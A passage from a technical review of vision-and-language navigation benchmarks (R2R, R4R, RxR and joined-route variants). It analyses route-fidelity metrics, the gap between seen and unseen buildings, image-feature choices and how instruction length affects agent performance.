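The paths taken by successful agents are stronger evidence for R4R's design than the comparison of rewards. On R2R, agents that reached the goal had nearly always stayed close to the reference path, because there are few other ways to reach the goal of a short, direct route. Even the random agent's chance successes scored 71 on average. On R4R, trained agents that reached the goal had often taken a quite different route. Success is therefore a fairly good measure of whether an agent followed the route on R2R, but not on R4R.

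An agent can get a high nDTW on R2R with little skill. Ku and colleagues tested an agent that is given the correct first step and then goes straight ahead for a fixed number of steps, without reading the instructions. Its nDTW was 52.6 on R2R's val unseen set, close to the 54.4 of the trained goal-reward agent. On Room-across-Room (RxR), where paths are less direct, the same method scored 25.9.

Better training can make success on R4R more meaningful. Deng and colleagues' planner keeps a map of the places it has seen and can return to any of them in a single decision. It learns only by imitation, with no reward. When it strays during training, it is taught the action that brings its route closest to the reference path, as measured by a similarity score, rather than the next step on the shortest path to the goal. On R4R it succeeded in 30.2% of episodes, with a CLS of 44.4 and an SDTW of 17.5.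 Dividing SDTW by the success rate gives an average nDTW of 58 in successful episodes.

The map and the corrections changed together on R4R, but the group separated their effects on R2R. The same planner succeeded in 46% of unseen R2R episodes with shortest-path corrections and in 52% with corrections based on the reference path. Bringing a lost agent back to the described route seems to help even on R2R, perhaps because the instruction then matches what the agent sees.

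### Whether it is fair to score the route

A route score on R2R or R4R can penalise an agent for a valid reading of its instruction. Anderson and colleagues chose not to score routes, noting that "many instructions do not specify the path that should be taken."

Suppose an instruction says to cross the dining room and stop at the kitchen door. The reference path has five viewpoints and passes to the left of the table. The agent passes to the right, over the same distance, and each of the three middle viewpoints on the reference path is 2 m from the nearest viewpoint on the agent's path. The agent has followed the instruction, and its success and SPL are both 1. Its nDTW is exp(−6 / 15), or 0.67. Its coverage is 0.71, and because it walked further than the distance expected for that coverage, its CLS is 0.71², or 0.50.

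Human followers also lose points for route fidelity. On RxR, they succeeded in 90% to 97% of val unseen episodes, depending on the language, but their average nDTW was only 78 to 82, even with the weaker attempts left out. Ku and colleagues point out that an instruction can have several correct interpretations. An agent with an nDTW of 80 might therefore have no errors left to fix. The practical ceiling may well be lower for R2R and R4R, because R2R's instruction writers had less reason than RxR's to describe the path.

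The objection is much weaker when an agent skips a large part of the route. No reasonable reading of "go to the exit door, then enter the bedroom" lets the agent skip the exit door. Harmless detours around tables also can't explain an average nDTW of 40 among successes, since people reach about 80 on RxR's longer paths. Route scores on R4R are therefore good at detecting agents that ignore half of the instruction, but they can't reliably rank two agents that both follow it reasonably well, for example by a two-point difference in CLS.

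Scoring each half of the route separately would avoid much of the difficulty. The scores would show whether the agent reached the first goal and then the second, and leave it free to choose its way in between. *SeqWalker* (2026), a study of agents that carry out several navigation tasks in a row, supplements the usual measures with separate scores for completing each subtask. R4R would suit this approach because the end of the first R2R path is known for every joined route.

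Route scores also don't show why an agent left the reference path. Dai, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-6-Astra Lights Up Embodied Navigation*, tested a general-purpose AI model three times on 100 R2R instructions from val unseen, without the navigation graph. At its highest reasoning setting, the model succeeded in 81.3% of episodes. Its median nDTW among successes was about 90 in each run, but 22 of the 244 successes scored below 50.

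In one episode, the instruction led from a kitchen through a small living area to a bedroom on the left. The model entered a different bedroom, detected a mismatch between its route and the instruction, returned to the kitchen and found the right room, stopping 0.7 m from the goal. Its nDTW was 27.5. An agent that ignored the instruction and reached the goal by chance could have received the same score, even though this model corrected its route by checking it against the instruction.

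## Redrawing the line between seen and unseen

In *Diagnosing the Environment Bias in Vision-and-Language Navigation*, Zhang, Tan and Bansal (2020) tried to test separately whether unfamiliar wording, layouts or appearances cause the performance gap between seen and unseen environments.

Their baseline was a version of Fried and colleagues' panoramic agent trained only by imitation. On R2R it succeeded in 56.1% of val seen episodes and 47.5% of val unseen episodes, a gap of 8.6 points. On the training instructions, it succeeded 88.3% of the time. Its success rate therefore fell by 32.2 points on new instructions in the training buildings, nearly four times the further drop in new buildings.

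### Wording and layout

Instructions for a new building might be worded differently from the training instructions. To check this, Zhang and colleagues measured how closely each validation instruction resembled the training instructions, using two standard scores for comparing texts. ROUGE-L is based on the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order, and BLEU-4 is based on shared runs of up to four words.

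Instructions for seen and unseen buildings resembled the training text about equally. The agent did better on instructions closer to the training text, but among equally close ones it still did better in seen buildings. Unfamiliar wording therefore doesn't explain the performance gap between seen and unseen buildings. The gap might come from what the words refer to, since "stop by the white couch" can match a training sentence exactly and still mean a couch the agent has never seen.

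The group then trained the agent with zeros in place of its image features, as Hu and colleagues had done. It succeeded in 38.5% of val seen episodes and 41.0% of val unseen episodes. Images thus raised success by 17.6 points in seen buildings but only 6.5 in unseen ones.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the navigation graph is not a dominant cause of the gap between seen and unseen environments, and this holds for the graph on its own. But their test used an agent without images, which cannot tell which viewpoint it is at, so the test would not detect whether a normal agent relies on a remembered layout or on action priors.

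### Cutting the training buildings in two

R2R's val seen set cannot show whether an agent has learned a whole building or only the routes it trained on. Zhang and colleagues mapped one training building and found that nearly every viewpoint on its val seen paths was also on a training path, which makes the set easy.

To separate the two kinds of familiarity, they cut some of the training buildings in two and trained the agent on one side only. One version cut between floors and the other cut a building into areas. Each version has three test sets:

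- Path-seen instructions follow new paths that meet the training paths.
- Path-unseen instructions follow paths on the other side of the cut, which never meet a training path.
- The new-building set is R2R's val unseen, unchanged.

| Test set | Area cut, instructions | Area cut, success | Floor cut, instructions | Floor cut, success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path-seen | 1,230 | 58.9% | 867 | 62.5% |
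| Path-unseen | 1,098 | 52.6% | 2,324 | 47.8% |
| New buildings | 2,349 | 46.7% | 2,349 | 42.4% |

When the split was by floor, success fell by 14.7 points from path-seen to path-unseen within the training buildings, and by another 5.4 points in new buildings. Nearly three-quarters of the total drop therefore occurred in the training buildings, compared with about half when the split was by area.

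If each path counts as one trial, the 14.7-point drop is more than four times its standard error. Each of the other three drops is about twice its standard error, so they are less certain individually, though all go in the same direction.

The two sides of a cut can also differ in content. If the bedrooms are upstairs and the kitchen is downstairs, an agent trained on one floor encounters new kinds of room on the other. The floor cut may also have removed practice with stairs. About 1,000 of R2R's instructions for the training buildings are in none of the resulting sets, probably because their paths cross the cut. Losing that practice could be one reason success in new buildings fell from 47.5% with the original training set to 42.4%, although the agent also had 22% fewer instructions to learn from.

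### Distance from the training paths

Zhang and colleagues also asked whether success declines gradually with distance from the training paths. They defined the distance of a path in two steps, where d is the distance along the navigation graph:

distance(v) = min over training viewpoints u of d(v, u)

distance(path) = max over viewpoints v on the path of distance(v)

A path's distance is thus set by its most remote viewpoint. They sorted the path-unseen instructions into four groups:

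| Cut | Nearest | Second | Third | Farthest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area | 56.3% (5–13 m) | 56.2% (14–16 m) | 50.5% (17–21 m) | 43.6% (22–57 m) |
| Floor | 58.5% (5–10 m) | 47.9% (11–13 m) | 42.9% (14–17 m) | 44.1% (18–52 m) |

The farthest groups did about as badly as new buildings, where success was 46.7% for the area cut and 42.4% for the floor cut. Zhang and colleagues interpret their results as showing that agents separately benefit from paths that meet training paths, from regions near those paths, and from training buildings generally. Judging by these figures, the evidence for a separate building effect looks weak, because being in a training building gave no clear advantage once the path was far enough away.

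If the four groups are about equal in size, each group in the area cut has roughly 90 paths and a standard error of about 5 points. Only large buildings have paths more than 20 m from the training data, and large buildings may be harder to navigate regardless of that distance.

Comparisons with new buildings also depend on which 11 buildings R2R set aside. *EnvEdit* (Li, Tan and Bansal, 2022) lists one agent's success rate in each building, and the rates range from 16.7% to 77.8%. The extremes come from small samples, since the reported percentages fit buildings with just 18 and 45 instructions. Without those two buildings, the range is still 42.7% to 69.1%. A difference of five or six points between path-unseen and new-building scores could easily reflect which buildings are in each set.

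### Replacing the image features

Zhang and colleagues suspected that the agent was learning too much about surface appearance. Their baseline uses ResNet-152, an image-recognition network that represents each view as 2,048 numbers, which capture colour and texture as well as the kinds of object present. Styles vary between houses and rooms, so an agent that has learned what a chair looks like in its training buildings may not recognise one in a new building.

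To test this, they kept the agent and its training the same but replaced the 2,048 numbers with descriptions that contain less about appearance:

- ImageNet labels are the probabilities that ResNet assigns to the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, the photograph collection it trained on.
- Detected objects are 152 numbers, one for each type of object. Each adds up the area of every such object in the view, multiplied by the detector's confidence. Two chairs that fill 10% and 5% of the view, with confidences of 0.9 and 0.6, give 0.09 + 0.03 = 0.12.
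- True segmentation uses Matterport3D's own labels, which assign each part of an image to a class such as wall or chair. The agent receives the area of each of 42 classes.
- Learned segmentation uses a small network's estimates of those 42 areas. The network learned from 51 training buildings, and the group used the other 10 to tune it.

The table gives success rates in per cent. A negative gap means that the agent did better in unseen buildings.

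| Image features | R2R seen | R2R unseen | R2R gap | R4R seen | R4R unseen | R4R gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 56.1 | 47.5 | 8.6 | 54.6 | 30.7 | 23.9 |
| ImageNet labels | 47.1 | 48.2 | −1.1 | 28.7 | 28.9 | −0.2 |
| Detected objects | 55.9 | 50.0 | 5.9 | 48.8 | 32.0 | 16.8 |
| True segmentation | 55.6 | 56.2 | −0.6 | 47.6 | 35.9 | 11.7 |
| Learned segmentation | 52.6 | 53.3 | −0.7 | 38.0 | 34.3 | 3.7 |

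The learned segmentation result on R2R is the most informative. The small network computes its 42 areas from the same ResNet features that the baseline receives, so the agent gets no extra input in a new building. Its success rate in new buildings was still 5.8 points higher than the baseline's. Discarding most of the detail evidently helped, although the small network had also learned from Matterport3D's labels, which the baseline never had.

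Which detail in the features widened the gap is less clear. Zhang and colleagues blame low-level appearance, but 2,048 numbers can also identify a particular viewpoint, which could let an agent recall which way the training paths went. The 42 areas identify viewpoints much less reliably, so both explanations predict a smaller gap with simpler features. The study does not include a control that could help separate them, such as 42 numbers that preserve colour and texture but not object types.

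### A smaller gap is not always an improvement

The seen-unseen gap can shrink because an agent gets better in new buildings or because it gets worse in familiar ones:

change in gap = change in seen score − change in unseen score

On R4R, learned segmentation cut the gap in success rate between seen and unseen buildings from 23.9 points to 3.7. Success fell by 16.6 points in seen buildings, from 54.6% to 38.0%, and rose by 3.6 points in unseen buildings, from 30.7% to 34.3%. More than four-fifths of the narrowing therefore came from the agent doing worse in seen buildings. The improvement in unseen buildings is useful, but much smaller than the change in the gap.

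The results with ImageNet labels show more clearly that a small gap can be misleading. The labels almost eliminated the R4R gap between seen and unseen buildings by lowering both scores, so the agent with the smallest gap was also the worst in unseen buildings. On R2R, the labels lowered the score in seen buildings by 9 points and raised it in unseen buildings by less than one.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the problem in a footnote about an earlier agent that succeeded in 31% of episodes in both seen and unseen buildings. R2R's random agent also has almost no gap. The gap is therefore informative only when reported with the seen and unseen scores.

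Learned segmentation narrowed but did not close the gap between seen and unseen buildings for two other agents that the group tested on R2R. The gap fell from 25.9 points to 14.4 for Self-Monitoring and from 21.1 to 7.9 for a related agent, Regretful. Their success in unseen buildings rose by 2.6 and 4.6 points, respectively, but each lost nearly 9 points in seen buildings.

### Why the gap is larger on R4R

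With ResNet features, the same kind of agent had a gap of 8.6 points on R2R and 23.9 on R4R. Zhou and colleagues take the large R4R gaps of earlier agents as a sign that those agents severely overfit their training buildings. That may be true, but R4R uses the same buildings as R2R, so overfitting to them doesn't explain why the gap nearly triples.

Surprisingly, success in seen buildings hardly changed from R2R (56.1%) to R4R (54.6%), although R4R's routes are twice as long. If an agent had to complete two R2R paths in a row, with the same chance of success on each, it would succeed in about 31% of seen episodes and 23% of unseen ones, a gap of about 9 points. This estimate is rough, because an agent can miss the first goal on R4R and still reach the second, but it suggests that longer routes alone need not widen the gap between seen and unseen buildings.

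Several explanations remain, and the published scores cannot separate them:

- R4R's val seen set has only 115 joined paths, so its scores are imprecise. Chance probably doesn't account for the whole difference between the two gaps, but it could account for several points.
- Those 115 joined paths may be unusually easy. Other agents have large R4R gaps too, including *StratXplore* (2024), with 66% in seen buildings and 35% in unseen ones. They all use the same val seen set, however, so an easy set would inflate every gap.
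- Each R2R training instruction occurs about 33 times in R4R's training set, in combination with different partners. This gives an agent many more chances to memorise its training buildings.
- An agent that gets lost on a long route may find its way back more easily in a building it knows.
- Buildings with many R2R paths count for more in R4R's val unseen set than in R2R's, because they supply so many of the pairs, and they may be harder.
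- An order to stop halfway, or a stretch that neither instruction describes, may cause more trouble in unfamiliar surroundings.

Surface appearance probably does not fully explain the gap between seen and unseen buildings, because using true segmentation removed the gap on R2R but left one of 11.7 points on R4R. Scoring agents on more R4R paths through the training buildings would settle the first two issues, but the agents must not have trained on those paths.

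### Environmental dropout

In *Learning to Navigate Unseen Environments*, published a year before the re-splitting study, Tan, Yu and Bansal (2019) proposed a way to make the training buildings look more varied. Ordinary dropout sets randomly chosen image features to zero, with a new choice for every view. This might remove a chair from one view but leave it in the next, which makes the building inconsistent.

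Environmental dropout uses the same selection throughout a building. If f is the list of features for a view, the agent receives

f′ = f ⊙ ξ

where ⊙ multiplies the two lists number by number. Each number in ξ is 0 with probability p and 1/(1 − p) otherwise, which keeps the average size of the features the same. With p = 0.5, about half the features disappear and the rest double. The agent still receives the correct direction of each view, and the navigation graph stays as it was.

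Removing visual features is meant to imitate a building without a certain type of object, such as chairs. In practice a single feature rarely corresponds to one type of object, so the altered building is new to the agent but nobody could picture it. A speaker model then writes an instruction for a route through the altered building, and the agent trains on that route with the same features missing.

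Tan and colleagues compared this with several alternatives on R2R. Success rates are in per cent:

| Training | Val seen | Val unseen | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human instructions only | 55.3 | 46.5 | 8.8 |
| Machine-written instructions added | 58.1 | 48.2 | 9.9 |
| The same, with ordinary feature dropout | 58.4 | 48.4 | 10.0 |
| Environmental dropout, different selections for speaker and agent | 57.3 | 49.0 | 8.3 |
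| Environmental dropout, same selection for both | 62.1 | 52.2 | 9.9 |

Environmental dropout raised success by 4.0 points in both seen and unseen buildings compared with machine-written instructions alone. The gap between the two stayed at 9.9 points, so it does not reflect the improvement. The equal gains fit the finding that agents struggle with unfamiliar paths inside their training buildings, since a method that prevents them from memorising particular places should help there too.

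The benefit largely disappeared when the speaker and the agent were missing different features, because the instruction could then mention something the agent could not see.

The group chose when to stop training by checking success on val unseen, which could have inflated the val unseen score. It probably did so very little, because the agent still succeeded in 51.5% of episodes in the 18 test buildings.

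Tan and colleagues also reversed the gap by training the agent in the val unseen buildings. They used the speaker to generate instructions for routes there, with no human instructions for those buildings. Success on val unseen rose to 61.9%, or 64.5% with environmental dropout, while the agent with dropout scored only 54.7% on val seen. This training breaks R2R's rule against exploring a building beforehand, but the result is strong evidence that the gap depends on which buildings the agent has trained in, not on val unseen being harder. The experiment cannot separate the effects of appearance and layout, because the agent became familiar with both.

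### Newer image encoders

If surface appearance causes much of the gap, an image encoder (the network that turns pictures into features) that mainly captures what objects are should help most in new buildings. CLIP is a natural candidate because it learned from 400 million pictures paired with text. In *Data or Language Supervision*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained CLIP and DINO, an encoder that learns without text, on the same pictures. CLIP's features captured more about object categories, while DINO's responded more to colours and styles.

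Shen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *How Much Can CLIP Benefit Vision-and-Language Tasks?*, put CLIP into the agent of Tan and colleagues. Without machine-written instructions, success on val unseen rose from 48.2% with ResNet-152 to 52.6% with a smaller CLIP network and 54.7% with the largest CLIP network they tried. Since the smaller network also beat ResNet-152, size does not explain CLIP's advantage. But they report no val seen scores for this comparison, so CLIP may have helped just as much in familiar buildings.

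Li and colleagues tested the effect of appearance more directly by editing the training buildings. One of their methods repaints the photographs in the styles of various artworks but leaves the rooms, objects and instructions unchanged. Adding the repainted buildings to the training set raised the success rate on val unseen even for agents that used CLIP features, from 51.3% to 56.5% with one version of CLIP and from 55.1% to 58.2% with another.

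With the second version of CLIP, repainting an entire building in one style gave 55.8%, barely above the 55.1% without repainting, while using a different style at each viewpoint gave the full 58.2%. Perhaps a building in a single new style is just one more building to memorise, whereas changing styles make it harder to recognise any particular place. If so, the experiment has the same ambiguity as the feature replacements, because repainting prevents an agent both from relying on surface appearance and from recognising a viewpoint and recalling the way.

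Tan and Bansal are co-authors of the re-splitting study, environmental dropout, the CLIP comparison and *EnvEdit*, so results from other groups are especially useful. *History Aware Multimodal Transformer for Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2021) compares encoders in a different agent. Some versions first practised related tasks, such as predicting the next action or the relative position of two views:

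| Image encoder | Practice tasks | Val seen | Val unseen | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | No | 65.5 | 54.4 | 11.1 |
| ResNet-152 | Yes | 69.3 | 63.5 | 5.8 |
| Vision transformer | Yes | 75.7 | 64.4 | 11.3 |
| Vision transformer, trained along with the agent | Yes | 75.0 | 65.7 | 9.3 |

The practice tasks nearly halved the gap without any change to the image features, mainly by raising success in unseen buildings by 9.1 points. Replacing ResNet with a vision transformer, a newer type of encoder, then almost doubled the gap, because it helped much more in seen buildings than in unseen ones. This vision transformer was trained on ImageNet's categories, not text, so the result doesn't contradict the findings on CLIP, but it does show that a more powerful encoder can give an agent more to memorise.

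Later results with CLIP suggest that the choice of encoder matters less once an agent has enough varied training. The agents in *Scaling Data Generation in Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2023) trained in many more buildings, and they scored about 78% on val unseen and 80% to 81% on val seen with each of three sizes of CLIP.

A good encoder also doesn't guarantee that an agent uses its images. *Seeing is Believing?* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) studied an agent with CLIP features on REVERIE, a dataset that uses the same buildings but has instructions describing a goal object instead of a route. One part of the agent compares neighbouring viewpoints, and another compares places across the map it has built so far. Replacing the first part's image input with random noise lowered success in unseen buildings only from 51.6% to 48.7%. Removing that part lowered it to 43.9%, so much of the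 part's contribution did not depend on the images.

Unseen buildings remain a problem for recent agents. *Instruction-as-State* (2026) reports that its method generally brings smaller gains there than in seen buildings. Its inspection of failures suggests that new object layouts, appearances and connections between rooms all contribute. Repainting changes only the appearance. Li and colleagues also describe an earlier method that joins pieces of paths from different buildings, which changes how the rooms connect but not the photographs. Testing both changes on one agent, with val seen scores as well as val unseen ones, would give a better idea of how much appearance and room connections each contribute.

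## Longer routes: joined instructions compared with instructions written whole

Researchers have tested agents on longer routes in two ways. Some join more of R2R's short routes and their instructions, as R4R does. Others choose new routes and have people write directions for each one from start to finish.

### Joining three and four routes

*BabyWalk* asks whether an agent can learn from short instructions and then follow long ones, which would save the cost of collecting long ones for training. To test this, the paper joined R2R paths in threes to make R6R and in fours to make R8R, using R2R's training and val unseen sets:

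| | R2R | R4R | R6R | R8R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2R paths in each route | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Training instructions | 14,039 | 233,532 | 89,632 | 94,731 |
| Val unseen instructions | 2,349 | 45,234 | 35,777 | 43,273 |
| Average words per instruction | 29.4 | 58.4 | 91.2 | 121.6 |

Each val unseen path in R2R has three instructions, so a route made of three paths could have 27 combined instructions and a route made of four could have 81. The val unseen totals for R6R and R8R are not multiples of three, so these datasets must leave out some combinations. As in R4R, every val unseen route is built from the same 783 paths, so a difference of a point or two in success rate could easily be chance.

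### Training on one length and testing on another

*BabyWalk* trained a separate version of its agent on each of the four datasets and tested every version on all four. The table gives results in unseen buildings. Each pair gives the success rate in per cent, then SDTW, which also measures how closely the agent followed the route.

| Training set | Tested on R2R | Tested on R4R | Tested on R6R | Tested on R8R |
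|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2R | 43.8 / 36.9 | 21.4 / 13.8 | 21.7 / 11.2 | 20.7 / 9.8 |
| R4R | 34.1 / 27.8 | 27.3 / 17.3 | 25.5 / 13.6 | 23.1 / 11.1 |
| R6R | 30.6 / 25.4 | 24.3 / 15.1 | 22.0 / 11.8 | 21.0 / 9.9 |
| R8R | 32.1 / 26.2 | 24.4 / 15.2 | 22.9 / 11.8 | 22.0 / 10.1 |

The version trained on R4R did slightly better on R8R, which has the longest routes, than the version trained on R8R itself. A shortage of long training routes is therefore probably not the main reason for the low scores on R8R.

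For the R4R-trained version, success fell only from 27.3% on R4R to 23.1% on R8R, but SDTW fell by more than a third. Average nDTW in successful episodes was therefore 63 on R4R and 48 on R8R. The agent still reached the goal fairly often on the longer routes but followed the described path less closely.

Every version trained on joined routes did about 10 points worse on R2R than the version trained on R2R, even though the joined routes consist of R2R's own training paths. The paper suggests that moving from R2R to R4R is easier than the reverse, because success falls by 5.9 points rather than 9.7. But both losses are 22% of the score that an agent would get if it were trained on the dataset used for testing. A random agent succeeds in 13.8% of R4R episodes but only about 5% of R2R episodes. The trained agent lost 44% of its advantage over the random agent when it moved from R2R to R4R,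 and 25% in the other direction.

Other agents in the experiment may have learned how far to walk. One was Reinforced Cross-Modal Matching, which *Stay on the Path* used to compare rewards. After training on R2R with a fidelity reward, it walked an average of 10.2 m on R2R's unseen routes, with a success rate of 42.1%. After training on R4R with a fidelity reward, it walked an average of 17.7 m on the same routes, and its success rate was 29.1%. Training on R4R might have biased it towards long routes, or taught it to keep walking after an order to stop.

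### Reaching the goal by stopping early

Success sometimes rose when the routes got longer. The table gives success rates for two of the agents that *BabyWalk* compared with its own, Reinforced Cross-Modal Matching with a goal reward and the backtracking agent of Ke and colleagues:

| Agent | Training set | R4R | R6R | R8R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal reward | R2R | 14.7 | 22.4 | 12.4 |
| Ke and colleagues | R2R | 13.3 | 26.0 | 11.1 |
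| Goal reward | R4R | 28.7 | 19.3 | 22.8 |
| Ke and colleagues | R4R | 36.2 | 22.1 | 27.7 |

After training on R2R, all six comparison agents did better on R6R than on R4R or R8R. After training on R4R, they all did better on R8R than on R6R.

A likely explanation is that agents stopped after the number of paths they had been trained to follow. An agent trained on R2R would stop after the first path of an R6R route, with two paths left. An agent trained on R4R would also have two paths left on R8R. These are the cases where success rose. Two remaining paths may lead out and back again, which would put the final goal close to the agent. If only one path remains in R6R or R8R, the goal cannot be that close. An R2R path ends at least 5 m from its start, and the joined paths are at most 0.5 m apart, so the goal is at least 4.5 m away.

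The distances walked support this explanation. After training on R2R, the goal-reward agent walked only 14.2 m on average on R6R, where three R2R paths of ordinary length would total about 30 m. The paper does not discuss the pattern. Counting the goals that lie within 3 m of an earlier join would test the explanation directly. Until someone does this, the success rates of these agents on R4R, R6R and R8R are poor evidence of how well they handle longer routes. SDTW is less misleading. The goal-reward agent trained on R4R succeeded in 22.8% of R8R episodes, but its SDTW was only 5.1, so its nDTW averaged 22 in the episodes where it succeeded.

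### Cutting a long instruction into steps

*BabyWalk*'s own agent reads a long instruction one step at a time. A program splits the instructions into steps, with an average of 1.8 per instruction in R2R, 3.6 in R4R, 5.6 in R6R and 7.4 in R8R. Longer routes have more steps, but the average step is about 16 words in all four datasets.

While working on step m, the agent reads the text of that step and a summary of the earlier ones, which covers both their wording and the route it took. Each earlier step i counts towards the summary in proportion to

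exp(−γ(m − 1 − i))

With γ = 0.5, the most recent step counts about 1.65 times as much as the one before it.

Training has two phases. In the first, the agent learns each step separately by imitation, starting from the correct place. The program estimates which part of the reference path belongs to each step by matching the objects named in the text with those visible along the path. In the second, the agent learns by reinforcement, practising only the last step of a route at first, then the last two, then three and finally four.

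Four steps cover roughly a whole R4R route but only the second half of an R8R route. In this phase, an agent training on R8R therefore practises runs no longer than an agent training on R4R does, which may explain why training on R8R brought no advantage.

Gradual practice improved the agent's SDTW on R4R. The score was 11.1 after imitation alone. Reinforcement on the whole instruction at once raised it to 13.6, while building up to four steps raised it to 17.3. The summary of earlier steps, which tells the agent what it has already done, mattered even more. Without it, SDTW fell to 9.9 and success fell from 27.3% to 18.9%.

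These experiments did not test the same agent with uncut instructions, so they cannot show how much the cutting itself contributed. *SeqWalker* reports that comparison for a different agent, which moves without the navigation graph. At each moment, this agent compares the steps of its instruction with its camera image and reads only the best match, or the whole instruction if no step clearly fits. In unseen buildings it succeeded in 23% of episodes with uncut instructions, 26% when the program cut them at commas and 30% when it cut them at full stops. (The paper later describes the best version as comma-based, so it is unclear which punctuation mark produced the 30%.) Using a larger language model helped less than cutting the instructions. With uncut instructions, a model with 13 billion parameters reached 27%, less than a model with 0.5 billion parameters reached with cut ones.

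Cutting instructions into steps works particularly well for joined instructions, because nothing in the second half of an R4R instruction refers back to the first half. The program also seems to rarely put text from both sides of a join into one step, since the average number of steps exactly doubles from R2R to R4R.

An agent can therefore do well on R4R, R6R and R8R by following short instructions one after another and keeping track of its progress. These skills are useful for following long directions, but they are only part of the task. Someone describing a long route as a whole might say "go back to the sofa you passed" or "take the next door after that", and splitting those directions into short instructions can separate such a phrase from what it refers to.

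### How Room-across-Room chose its routes

Room-across-Room (RxR) has instructions for whole routes. Ku and colleagues set four requirements for its paths, the first two aimed at R2R's uniform lengths and its shortest-path rule:

- Path lengths should vary a lot.
- Some paths should approach the goal indirectly.
- Paths should be natural to describe, without loops or constant changes of direction.
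- Together, the paths should cover each building's viewpoints evenly, so that the instructions mention as many different places and objects as possible.

To meet the first three, the group chose rooms before viewpoints. They listed every sequence of up to five connected rooms that spans at most two floors and never repeats a room. For each sequence, they picked a random start in the first room and a random goal in the last. The path is the shortest one that passes through the rooms in that order. A route from a bedroom to a kitchen can therefore go through the dining room even if the hallway opens directly into the kitchen.

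To even out the coverage, they then built the dataset one path at a time, always adding the candidate with the lowest value of

d(p₁, p_m) / L + (1/m) Σ O(p_i)

Here p₁ to p_m are the viewpoints on the path, d is the shortest distance from start to goal, L is the length of the path, and O(p_i) is the number of paths already chosen that pass through viewpoint p_i. The first term is 1 for a shortest path and lower for a detour. The second term is low when the path visits viewpoints that few others have used.

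Suppose two candidate paths each connect viewpoints 10 m apart, and two chosen paths already pass through every viewpoint on both. A direct 10 m path scores 1 + 2 = 3, and a 16 m detour wins with a lower score of 0.625 + 2 = 2.625. The first term is never more than 1, so a path whose viewpoints average one fewer earlier visit always beats its rival, even if it is more direct. No path could exceed 40 m, and no building could have more than 500 paths.

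The resulting 16,522 paths are split into 11,089 for training, 1,232 for val seen, 1,517 for val unseen and 2,684 for testing. They average 14.9 m and 8 edges, compared with 9.4 m and 5 edges for R2R's training and validation paths, and vary far more in length.

In RxR, 44.5% of the paths are not the shortest route from start to goal. RxR paths are on average 27.4% longer than the shortest route, whereas paths in R4R's val unseen split are about twice as long as the shortest route. R4R is therefore the stricter test of whether an agent follows a detour, but RxR's detours are closer to what a person might ask for.

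### What people wrote for them

RxR's instructions are also denser than R2R's because Ku and colleagues wanted directions that would keep a follower on the path. The English instructions use nearly seven words per metre, compared with about three in R2R and the datasets made from it. RxR's instructions average 101 words in English and 78 across English, Hindi and Telugu, while R6R's joined instructions average 91 words for routes about twice as long.

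Sentences within an RxR instruction also depend on each other more than those in R2R. In a hand-checked sample of instructions for 25 paths, RxR instructions from US speakers had 5.3 references per instruction to something already mentioned, compared with 0.5 in R2R. Sequence words such as "next" appeared in 52% of the RxR instructions and 16% of the R2R ones. Joined instructions lack these connections, and cutting an instruction can break them.

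Recording and transcribing RxR's 126,069 instructions, each written whole, took about 16,000 hours, ten times as long as R2R took. The average instruction took 458 seconds. Other people then spent about another 4,600 hours following the instructions, which produced RxR's human success rate of 93.9%.

### Whether agents need to read them

Testing simple strategies on both datasets shows whether RxR removed R2R's biases. An agent that receives the correct first step and then goes straight ahead succeeds in 27.2% of R2R's val unseen episodes but only 13.7% of RxR's. A random agent does better on RxR (8.8%) than on R2R (5.1%), perhaps because RxR includes some very short routes.

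Ku and colleagues also trained versions of their agent without either images or instructions. With both inputs, the agent succeeded in 22% to 23% of RxR's val unseen episodes, depending on the language. Without images, it succeeded in 16% to 18%, and without instructions in 7.8%, which is no better than chance. On R2R, Anderson and colleagues' first agent had kept more than half of its success rate in unseen buildings without the instruction. The two agents differ in design, but the results suggest that an agent gains much less from habits learned in training on RxR than on R2R.

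RxR's seen-unseen gap was also small. Agents trained separately for each language averaged 28.8% on val seen and 28.5% on val unseen. RxR's val seen split has 1,232 paths, compared with 115 in R4R's, which makes the estimate of the gap far more precise.

The even coverage of viewpoints may have helped keep the gap between familiar and unfamiliar buildings small by weakening the action priors that agents can learn. But the agents also used image features from a network trained on captioned photographs, and their success in familiar buildings was low. There is no val seen score on R2R for the same agents, so the small gap cannot be attributed to the route design.

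### What transfer between the datasets can show

Ku and colleagues trained one agent on R2R and another on RxR, then tested each on both datasets. Their agent resembles Reinforced Cross-Modal Matching, so it can be roughly compared with the fidelity-reward agent in *BabyWalk*'s experiments. The table gives success rates in unseen buildings. The fourth column shows the success rate of the same design when trained and tested on the same dataset.

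| Training set | Test set | Success | Success after training on the test dataset | Random agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2R | R4R | 15.2 | 24.7 | 13.8 |
| R4R | R2R | 29.1 | 42.1 | 5.2 |
| R2R | RxR, English | 14.5 | 22.2 | 8.8 |
| RxR | R2R | 19.2 | 36.5 | 5.1 |

The agent trained on R2R did poorly on longer routes, both with joined instructions and with instructions written whole. On R4R, whose sentences come from the same writers as the training instructions, it barely beat chance. Transfer can therefore fail even when the style of instruction is familiar.

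An agent trained on RxR did worse on R2R than one trained on R4R. Ku and colleagues point out that an agent trained on RxR cannot exploit R2R's bias towards short, direct paths. Training on three languages at once may also explain part of the gap, since the multilingual agent scored 22.2% on RxR's English instructions, compared with 26.1% for an English-only agent. Training on both R2R and RxR gave the best R2R result, 37.8%, but hardly changed the scores on RxR.

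R4R joins existing R2R instructions, so the writers, guidelines and sentences stay the same, and a drop in performance from R2R to R4R cannot come from a new style of instruction. It can come from the longer routes, the instruction to stop halfway, the undescribed connection between the two original routes, or the doubling back. RxR avoids the problems created by joining because its instructions were made for whole routes. But its routes are longer and less direct than R2R's, its instructions are denser, and different people made them by speaking instead of typing. A drop from R2R to RxR could come from any of these changes.

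To test the effect of joining instructions directly, researchers could ask people to write whole instructions for existing R4R routes, following R2R's guidelines. An agent's scores with the joined and the whole instructions on the same routes would then differ only because of the wording. To test the effect of path length, researchers could train an agent on RxR's short paths and test it on the long ones, since the same people described both under the same guidelines.

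### Long routes in 2025 and 2026

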